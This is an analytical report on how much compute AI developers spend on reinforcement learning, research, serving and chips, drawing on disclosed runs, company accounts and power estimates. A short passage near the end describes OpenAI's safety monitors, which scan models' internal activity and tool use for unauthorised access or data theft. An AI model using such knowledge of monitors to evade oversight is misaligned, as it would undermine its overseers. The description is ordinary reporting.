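Software can greatly change utilisation. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 15 days on RL for the 7B Think model, then repeated the run with better infrastructure in six days and got similar performance. Part of the improvement came from starting a new rollout as soon as an old one finished. Without that, up to 54% of the compute for generation would have been wasted because finished slots would have sat idle until the longest answer was done.

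The 0.45% leaves out several things, most of which would raise it:

- Rollouts that the software discarded before training. Morrison and colleagues count the trainer's tokens, and the generator wrote more. To bring the RL share up to 1%, though, it would have had to write almost six times as many tokens as the trainer used.
- The scoring model. About a fifth of the RL problems were general chat, for which Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, as a judge. If it read every such rollout in full, it would add about 5% to the RL total.
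- Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The counting rule ignores it, and its cost grows with the length of the text.
- Code execution. Amazon's cloud service ran the programs that the model wrote against test cases, so this work does not appear in the GPU-hours either.
- Evaluation and experiments, including the trial runs behind the final RL settings.

Even the chip-hours are uncertain. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. That is about 113,000 chip-hours, more than the 95,900 that Morrison and colleagues list for all the final RL on this model. The 21 days may include interruptions, or the two accounts may cover different parts of the run. Adding the first run's five days, at the same number of chips, brings the RL figure to about 140,000 chip-hours, or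 12% of the base model's total.

An analyst who starts from a laboratory's chips should use RL's share of chip-hours, because a chip generating rollouts is unavailable for other work however inefficiently it runs. For databases of training FLOP, the analyst should use the FLOP share, because adding the 9% chip-hour figure to Olmo 3's pretraining FLOP would overstate its RL compute twentyfold.

*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another open model, also gives compute in both GPU-hours and FLOP. Pretraining took about 235,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s and post-training took about 4,000, or 1.7% of the total. In FLOP, pretraining took 5.5 × 10^22 and post-training took 3.6 × 10^20, or 0.65% of the total. The gap between these two percentages is much smaller than for Olmo 3, possibly because the figures cover all post-training, including fine-tuning. The developers measured utilisation well below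 10% in post-training, against 21% in pretraining.

### Other disclosed RL runs

DeepSeek has published the chip-hours used to pretrain and post-train a model much closer to the frontier of its time. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800 hours for pretraining V3 and only 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as many. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips.) V3's post-training also drew on the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, so the 5,000 hours leave out some of the compute behind V3's reasoning ability.

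DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned by RL alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. The two runs total 142,000 chip-hours, or 5.3% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. R1 alone took 41,000 chip-hours, or 1.5%.

These hours provide a check on an outside estimate. Epoch AI cites a calculation by its researcher Ege Erdil that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around 20% of pretraining compute, and generated 2 trillion tokens. But 512 H800s running at their full rated 16-bit speed for all 278 hours could perform at most 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if generation used faster 8-bit arithmetic, reaching the estimate would require far higher utilisation than other developers have measured in RL. At 10% of the 16-bit speed, the two runs together would use 5 × 10^22 FLOP, under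 2% of pretraining compute. The estimate was therefore probably about ten times too high, even though DeepSeek had disclosed more about its reasoning model than most leading developers.

Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra from the 140,000 H100-hours that Nvidia reported for the RL stage. At 30% utilisation, that is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, under 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the original model, Llama 3.1 405B. At 10% utilisation, the RL compute would be a third as much. Nvidia used about as many chip-hours for RL as DeepSeek did for R1 and R1-Zero combined, but they were a much smaller share of pretraining compute because the base model was much larger.

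OpenAI and xAI have disclosed less. OpenAI said that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, its first reasoning model, and showed a chart of scores against training compute. Epoch AI reasons that the compute axis must show only RL compute, since the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total compute would have solved almost none of the problems. The chart gives the ratio between the two models' compute but not the absolute size of either run.

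xAI showed a chart of pretraining and RL compute at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), takes it to suggest that RL had grown as large as pretraining. If the bars represent chip-hours and xAI's RL ran at a third of the utilisation of its pretraining, RL was a third of pretraining in FLOP.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | RL as a share of pretraining | Type of evidence |
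|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 95,900 H100-hours | 9.1% of chip-hours, about 0.5% of FLOP | Measured chip-hours and trainer tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 with R1-Zero (2025) | About 142,000 H800-hours | 5.3% of chip-hours | Developer's rounded figures |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | 4,000 A100-hours, 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.7% of chip-hours, 0.65% of FLOP (all post-training) | Measured utilisation, rounded hours |
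| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% of FLOP | Developer's hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Steps, problems and rollouts | Under 0.01% of FLOP | Developer's inputs, with the length read off a graph |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Ten times o1 | Unknown | Claim, and a chart without a scale |
| xAI Grok 4 (July 2025) | Relative sizes of RL and pretraining | About 100%, unit unclear | Launch chart, as read by Ord |

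The evidence is weakest in the lower rows, which cover the developers whose leads matter most. The most precise figures come from developers that used RL on a modest scale.

### How large has RL become?

At the beginning of 2025, insiders and outsiders agreed that RL compute was small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January that all developers were spending little on the RL stage but were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI converted "hundreds of millions" to about 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs then, and concluded that o1, and most likely o3, had used less than that for RL. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, SemiAnalysis likewise found that laboratories generally used little compute for RL relative to pretraining. It also reproduced a slide from Dan Roberts of OpenAI under the caption "Where the labs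 want to go", and asked what was stopping RL compute from matching and then exceeding pretraining compute.

They disagreed more about how RL compute would grow. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. Epoch AI expected that, if this pace continued, RL would reach the scale of the largest complete training runs within a year or so, probably by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute, about fourfold a year, because developers would have no more chips to shift to it.

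This forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold a year, and its ratio to total training compute rises 250-fold. If Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was ten times too high, as DeepSeek's hours suggest, that error alone would delay the crossover by only about five months. But if RL compute grew tenfold every eight months, closing a thousandfold gap would take more than three years instead of 15 months. The evidence for the faster pace was one interval between two models from one company.

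Ord agrees that RL compute grew very fast from a small base but doubts that developers will keep scaling it. As an illustration, he supposes that RL brought o1's total training compute to 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's to 1.1 times. That tenfold increase in RL compute would have raised total training compute by less than a tenth. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

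He also argues that RL compute brings poor returns. He infers from OpenAI's charts that ten times as much RL training improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens when it answers. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he attributes this partly to how little information RL provides. A model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may get one score for thousands of tokens of work, which he says cuts the information per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In October 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close.

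Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies to Ord that the data on RL scaling are thin. The objection is fair, since he relies on a few of OpenAI's charts, and the o1 charts have no numbers on their compute axes. His estimate of GPT-5's RL has a similar weakness. He takes the fact that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks as a sign that OpenAI used ten times as much RL for GPT-5 than for o3. Better data or a better base model could produce the same gap. Also, on his illustrative figures for o1 and o3, another tenfold increase would bring RL level with pretraining, but he says OpenAI had not quite reached that point.

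For compute estimates, the two views differ mainly in what happens after RL compute matches pretraining compute. An estimate that leaves out RL misses at most about half of the final run's compute if developers stop increasing RL near that point, but the missing share keeps rising past half if RL grows while pretraining stays the same.

Experiments with small models don't settle this either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million (25% and 39% of pretraining compute). In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), by contrast, the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Leading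 models are many orders of magnitude larger, and a developer may choose a different split anyway, for instance because it can apply RL to an existing model without pretraining a new one.

The published runs support the first part of Epoch AI's forecast, that RL would grow quickly from almost nothing. DeepSeek used the equivalent of 0.2% of pretraining chip-hours for all of V3's post-training and 5.3% for R1 and R1-Zero, and Olmo 3 reached at least 9%. The evidence that RL compute will fully converge with pretraining compute comes mainly from xAI's chart. No measured run in the table is close to parity, and EngGPT2 still used very little post-training compute in 2026.

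### Whether open models can stand in for closed ones

Open models are a reasonable guide to how RL uses chips. Developers often assign more chips to generation than to learning. Olmo 3 32B Think used 20 servers for generation and eight for learning, and the small RL runs in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 16 chips for generation and eight for learning. For Olmo 3 32B Instruct, generation and learning took equal chip-hours, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that generation used almost five times as much energy. Closed developers that use similar algorithms face the same generation bottleneck, since their models also have to write each rollout before it can be scored.

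Open models probably understate the size of the RL stage at richer laboratories, partly because their developers have less money for compute. Ettinger and colleagues ran out of compute and stopped the extended Olmo 3.1 run while its performance was still improving. A richer laboratory would probably have continued.

Second, developers of open models can train on the outputs of models that others have already trained with RL. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on data from o3-mini, and Nvidia used outputs from R1, before either began its own RL. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used reasoning generated by R1 and by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A laboratory building the most capable reasoning model has no better model to learn from and must do more of the RL itself. As Epoch AI points out, this makes it risky to infer RL compute from performance. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, for example, scored about as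 well as o1 on benchmarks after a comparatively small RL stage.

Better engineering, by contrast, reduces the chip-hours needed for the same rollouts by keeping chips busier, although the FLOP stay the same. Ettinger and colleagues made little effort to speed up the training side of the 32B run, because generation was so much slower, and suspected that they had arranged its chips poorly. Applying Olmo 3's 1.4% utilisation to a large commercial RL run could therefore underestimate the FLOP severalfold.

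Longer tasks may widen the gap between open and closed models. Morrison and colleagues expect training on tool use to raise the number of tokens per rollout, potentially by orders of magnitude. Even detailed open reports may not capture that growth. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, for example, measures only the part of the system that learns and leaves out generating and checking rollouts, which took most of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's RL.

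## Company accounts and the split between experiments, training and serving

A company's accounts cover everything it paid for over a period, including failed runs, models it never released and the compute that served its customers, while a technical report covers one model and includes only what the developer chooses. But accounts are in dollars, and companies sort costs by business purpose. They usually record compute for paying customers as a cost of revenue, and compute for experiments and training as research and development (R&D), together with researchers' salaries. Outsiders still have to separate the compute from the salaries, and the final training runs from the experiments.

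### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its spending on rented compute covers nearly all the compute it used. Epoch AI reconstructed that spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on amortised research compute. Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the 2024 charge may be smaller than what OpenAI spent that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It doesn't know how OpenAI separated training from research, so it counts both as research compute, for a total of about $5 billion, compared with roughly $2 billion for serving. With a three-year schedule, the research total would be $6 billion.

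The press reports gave no cost for final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that these runs cost roughly $500 million for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025, a tenth of the spending on research compute. For the reasoning models, it assumed that RL added between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster size and training time, priced at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, give a midpoint cost of about $390 million. The much lower benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would imply about $120 million, at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. At that cost, final runs would make up about 5% of research compute instead of 10%.

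The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year. In 2026, Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published leaked figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times had verified. The accounts show R&D costs of $7.81 billion for 2024, including salaries, which is consistent with $5 billion of compute.

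Cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, well above the $1.8 billion reported for inference. Part of the difference may be the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts that share at about 20%. Standard accounting would treat the payment as a cost of revenue, and subtracting it leaves $1.9 billion.

### The MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses

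Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their prospectuses. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs.

Developers pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released a quarter later. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its models released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its models released from October 2024 to September 2025. They then used the hardware method to convert each model's training FLOP to chip-hours and multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price.

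A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $2.2 million. Since nobody outside the companies knows the utilisation or price, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. In each repetition they applied the same draw to all models, so that errors in different models' costs would not cancel out.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research spending per dollar of final runs |
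|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its training cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The median is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies for all of MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but keeps its experiments in the total. If Hailuo took a third of MiniMax's research compute, in line with its share of revenue, the figure for the remaining models would be about 18%.

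Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during RL: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. It is unclear which range was used to calculate the published shares. The same RL run costs about three times as much at the midpoint of the lower range as at the midpoint of the higher one. Switching ranges changes the cost of the final run by only about 5% if RL took 1% as many FLOP as pretraining, but by 22% if it took 5% as many. Olmo 3's measured utilisation of about 1.4% falls only within the appendix's range.

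The $216 million for Z.ai covers only fees to outside compute providers, but the company also owns and leases some equipment. Including research on that equipment would push the company's share below 12.3%.

All three shares would probably be higher if measured in FLOP. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, the final runs would account for 18% of OpenAI's research FLOP, 22% of Z.ai's and 37% of MiniMax's.

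Final runs are still the smaller part of research compute after any of these corrections. Olmo 3's records support this, since development took 82% of chip-hours. But an outsider estimating a developer's total research compute from a known final run could multiply by anything from about four to ten, and has no good way to choose a factor for a company that has published no accounts.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

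Denain and Wu suggest that a developer behind the frontier can skip much of the experimentation by reading the leaders' papers, hearing rumours about their methods, training on their models' outputs, or studying how those models behave. Even knowing that something is possible helps it decide what to try. Final runs should therefore take a larger share of a follower's research compute than of a leader's.

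If that is right, comparing final runs understates the leader's advantage in research compute. Suppose two laboratories spend the same amount on final runs, but those runs make up 9.6% of research compute spending at the first, as at OpenAI, and 22.6% at the second, as at MiniMax. The first then spends 2.4 times as much on research compute. If the second had Z.ai's share of 12.3% instead, the ratio would be only 1.3.

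MiniMax appears to fit the hypothesis, and Anthropic has also accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to train MiniMax's own models. However, MiniMax's high share is due in large part to Hailuo, whose training cost is known only to within a factor of ten. Z.ai fits the hypothesis poorly because its share is close to OpenAI's.

Even a clear difference between the companies would have more than one explanation. OpenAI's research budget was 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's. A small company may run few experiments because it has copied what others found, or because it can't afford more. The sample has no followers with large budgets or leaders with small ones, so an analyst can't use it to separate these explanations. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

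### OpenAI's split in 2025

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute and $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, a nearly even split. They derived the inference figure from revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after inference costs.

The leaked accounts suggest a somewhat larger share for research. Zitron reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under R&D that year, and he takes most of this to be the cost of training. If all of it was compute, and Sevilla and colleagues are right about inference, research took 55% of the total. Research on other suppliers' chips would raise that share.

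The accounts also make it easy for an outsider to miss about half of OpenAI's spending on serving. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. Subtracting Microsoft's presumed 20% share of revenue leaves about $4.9 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that The Information reported for serving paying users. Serving free users cost around $4 billion more, which Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI books under sales and marketing, since free access is its main form of advertising.

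Sales and marketing came to $5.73 billion in 2025, which supports them, because their method of scaling up earlier marketing costs would put ordinary marketing at only about $1 billion. However, only $527 million of the payments to Microsoft fell under sales and marketing. Either OpenAI served most free users on other companies' chips, or it booked part of the cost of serving them elsewhere. If that part is in the R&D payments to Microsoft, those payments overstate research compute.

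### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, has pushed its listing to next year. Outsiders therefore have official figures for the first half of 2026 for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks this down into $2.38 billion for serving customers, at most $640 million for free access, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The table below includes free access under serving.

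| Company and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion | 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 66% |

OpenAI's fall from 74% to 49% is probably exaggerated, because the $1.8 billion for 2024 may not include free users. Anthropic's rise is better documented, since both figures come from the same filing. The two companies moved in opposite directions, so an analyst can't safely apply the split from one laboratory or year to another.

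Revenue would also have been a poor guide to serving costs. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the two half-years, but the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Assuming that the two grew together would have put serving at $14 billion in the first half of 2026, six times the actual figure and well above Anthropic's whole compute bill. The company says demand exceeded its available compute throughout, so a shortage of chips probably limited serving.

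OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't comparable. When customers buy access through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only the cut it receives, while Anthropic books the full price (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*).

The half-year figures are also quickly becoming outdated. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters combined. It estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These figures don't show how Anthropic divided the additional compute between experiments, training and serving.

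### Shared chips, partners and contracts

Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between research and serving. It might divide the cost by hours of use, or charge each team for the capacity reserved for it. If chips reserved for customers sit idle at night, the first method could spread the cost of that idle time over all uses, while the second could charge it to serving. Anthropic recognises the expense when a supplier makes the compute available, whether or not it uses the chips. The total therefore includes idle capacity, but outsiders can't tell which headings it falls under.

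The boundary between research and serving is blurred. Anthropic's R&D includes staff using Claude for their own work, which on a chip looks much like serving a customer. A developer may also train on its customers' conversations, in which case compute booked as serving also produces training data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose such compute separately, along with idle compute.

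Some serving costs do not appear in the developer's accounts. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models for products such as Copilot and runs them at its own expense. Epoch AI thinks this cost was significant in 2024 but possibly smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more than Microsoft's equivalents.

Anthropic's prospectus lists payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude under sales and marketing. These payments and other marketing came to about $3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the cost of serving customers. If any part of the payments to resellers covers the cost of their chips, the prospectus understates serving compute.

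Long contracts can make a company's current compute look larger than it is. Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in Anthropic's prospectus to between $782 billion and $807 billion, and Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion from a confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that such totals are not comparable, since they mix fixed commitments with potential spending, and Anthropic redacted its own total. Most of the money is for chips that suppliers will deliver over the next several years, and those chips should not count towards a compute lead until they are running.

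Contracts can also end early. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is due to supply Anthropic with Nvidia chips for about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Over a year, that is almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic, so cancelling would take chips from one laboratory and could give them to another.

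Two laboratories with the same compute bill may have different numbers of chips because contract prices vary. Anthropic says it bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds supply typically costs more per unit.

### Monitoring and safety work

Developers have also begun to use noticeable amounts of compute to monitor their own models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft.

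The 20% overhead for safety monitoring applies to only part of OpenAI's compute. The company requires this monitoring for RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra, a more capable model that it had not yet released. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the 20% figure reflects internal research.

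Suppose generating rollouts takes 71% of an RL stage's chip-hours, as it did for Olmo 3 32B Think. If OpenAI monitored all of those rollouts and the 20% figure applied to chip-hours, monitoring would add roughly 14% to the stage's chip-hours. An estimate based on the number and length of rollouts would miss this compute, but a total based on spending would include it, most likely under R&D.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic reported that 6% of its R&D compute during one week in July went to safety work as a whole, including alignment research, interpretability (the study of how models work internally)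 and evaluations. Safety work made up 12% of the R&D compute that AI agents directed.

These percentages have a different base from OpenAI's 20%, so they don't show which company uses more compute for safety. If R&D took two thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, as it did in the first half of the year, safety work used about 4% of the total.

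## Chip and power counts for individual laboratories

A count of a laboratory's chips covers every use of compute, including training models and serving customers, and also includes idle chips. Laboratories rarely publish these counts, so outsiders estimate them from chip sales, data centres' power capacity and payments for rented computing.

### From chips sold to chips used

Epoch AI launched three linked datasets in 2026. AI Chip Sales covers the chips that vendors have delivered, AI Chip Owners covers the companies that own them, and AI Chip Users covers the laboratories that use them.

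Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data describes the first step, converting Nvidia's revenue into chip counts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it assumes $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, so a billion dollars of sales means 24,000 to 30,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so the total is 60,000 to 77,000 H100e.

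Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on these numbers. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The difference in Blackwells is more than a million H100e, about as much as a large laboratory's whole fleet, although the model's higher Hopper count offsets a quarter of that.

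Estimates for other vendors can change by more. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes.

In the second step, Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought what. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data credits all of Google's custom chips (TPUs) to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, even if another company rents them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, and five American companies own over 70%.

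The third step is to subtract chips that are not yet running and work out who uses the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were operational if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. There is little evidence on this delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year that it happened "within weeks". Problems with a new chip can also delay installations across the industry, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly set back many GB200 installations by months.

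Epoch AI uses every step of this chain only for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose parent companies own chips. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing capacity, it starts its estimates from power or spending.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years as electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The conversion to chips is:

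*H100e = IT power ÷ power per installed chip × H100e per chip*

IT power is the peak draw of the servers and networking equipment, without cooling and other overheads. OpenAI did not say whether its 1.9 GW figure includes those overheads. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it does not, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power. If it does include them, the figure must be divided by 1.1 to 1.7. After also allowing for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI estimates 1,950 megawatts (MW) of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

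The next input is the mix of chips. Including its share of the server and other IT equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but provides as much compute as 2.5 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would have supported 1.34 million H100e if its whole fleet had consisted of H100s, and 2.36 million if it had consisted of GB200s.

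Epoch AI doesn't know OpenAI's mix of chips, so it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. Nvidia was switching from Hopper to Blackwell while OpenAI was adding two thirds of its capacity, so a longer delay means more Hoppers in the fleet and a lower total. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is four and a half times the estimate for a year earlier, although power only tripled, because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

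Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from the company's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It used the growth between the two years to estimate the spending rate at the end of 2025, then divided that rate by the price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At an illustrative $1.50 per H100e-hour, a fleet of that size would cost $21.5 billion a year. OpenAI spent less than that in 2025 because its fleet was smaller for most of the year.

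The agreement is good evidence for the estimates because one method depends on how much electricity chips draw and the other on what they cost to rent. It also supports reading the 1.9 GW as IT power. If the 1.9 GW included cooling, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e, around or below the bottom of the spending-based interval. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending-based estimate is 506,000 H100e and the power-based estimate is 384,000, but the intervals overlap.

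Neither estimate is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks those could add up to about 25%.

### Anthropic's power and spending

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. The best figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI.

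OpenAI may have been a biased source, but when addressing its investors it had more reason to understate a rival's capacity than to exaggerate it. Epoch AI suggests other explanations for the gap. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them, since many are Trainiums and TPUs. Its chips may also perform less computation per watt, or the two figures may be based on different accounting methods.

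The timing explanation has some support. If the $6.8 billion for the year covers the same costs as the $2.33 billion listed for the first half in Anthropic's prospectus, spending nearly doubled to about $4.5 billion in the second half. It reportedly reached about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Data-centre estimates also suggest that 42% is too low for the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips. A site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two sites. If Anthropic's whole fleet had been 42% of OpenAI's, or about 730,000 H100e, then all the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere would have totalled at most 230,000.

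Epoch AI therefore relies on the power figure. It assumes that Trainium2 chips accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's power and provided about 750 H100e per megawatt. It assumes that Anthropic's other chips provided about 980 H100e per megawatt. The resulting estimate is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

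Anthropic's spending does not narrow that interval much. At $3 billion a quarter, Anthropic would have paid about $1.15 per H100e-hour for 1.19 million H100e. The price would have been about $1.60 at the bottom of the interval and $0.80 at the top. The lowest price looks doubtful, but cheap custom chips and long contracts make most of the range plausible.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. To get from there to Google DeepMind, Epoch AI splits the running chips into two halves, because Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. It isn't clear whether she meant power, money or computing speed. DeepMind's models use part of each half, since businesses reach them through the cloud:

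*DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% of cloud compute + 0.5 × 57% of other compute = 46%*

Google has disclosed neither percentage. Epoch AI chose 35% partly by reasoning that Google probably used fewer than a million H100e to serve its Gemini models to businesses, because Anthropic had a larger share of that market and probably used fewer than a million for all its serving. An error in the Anthropic estimate could therefore make the DeepMind estimate wrong too.

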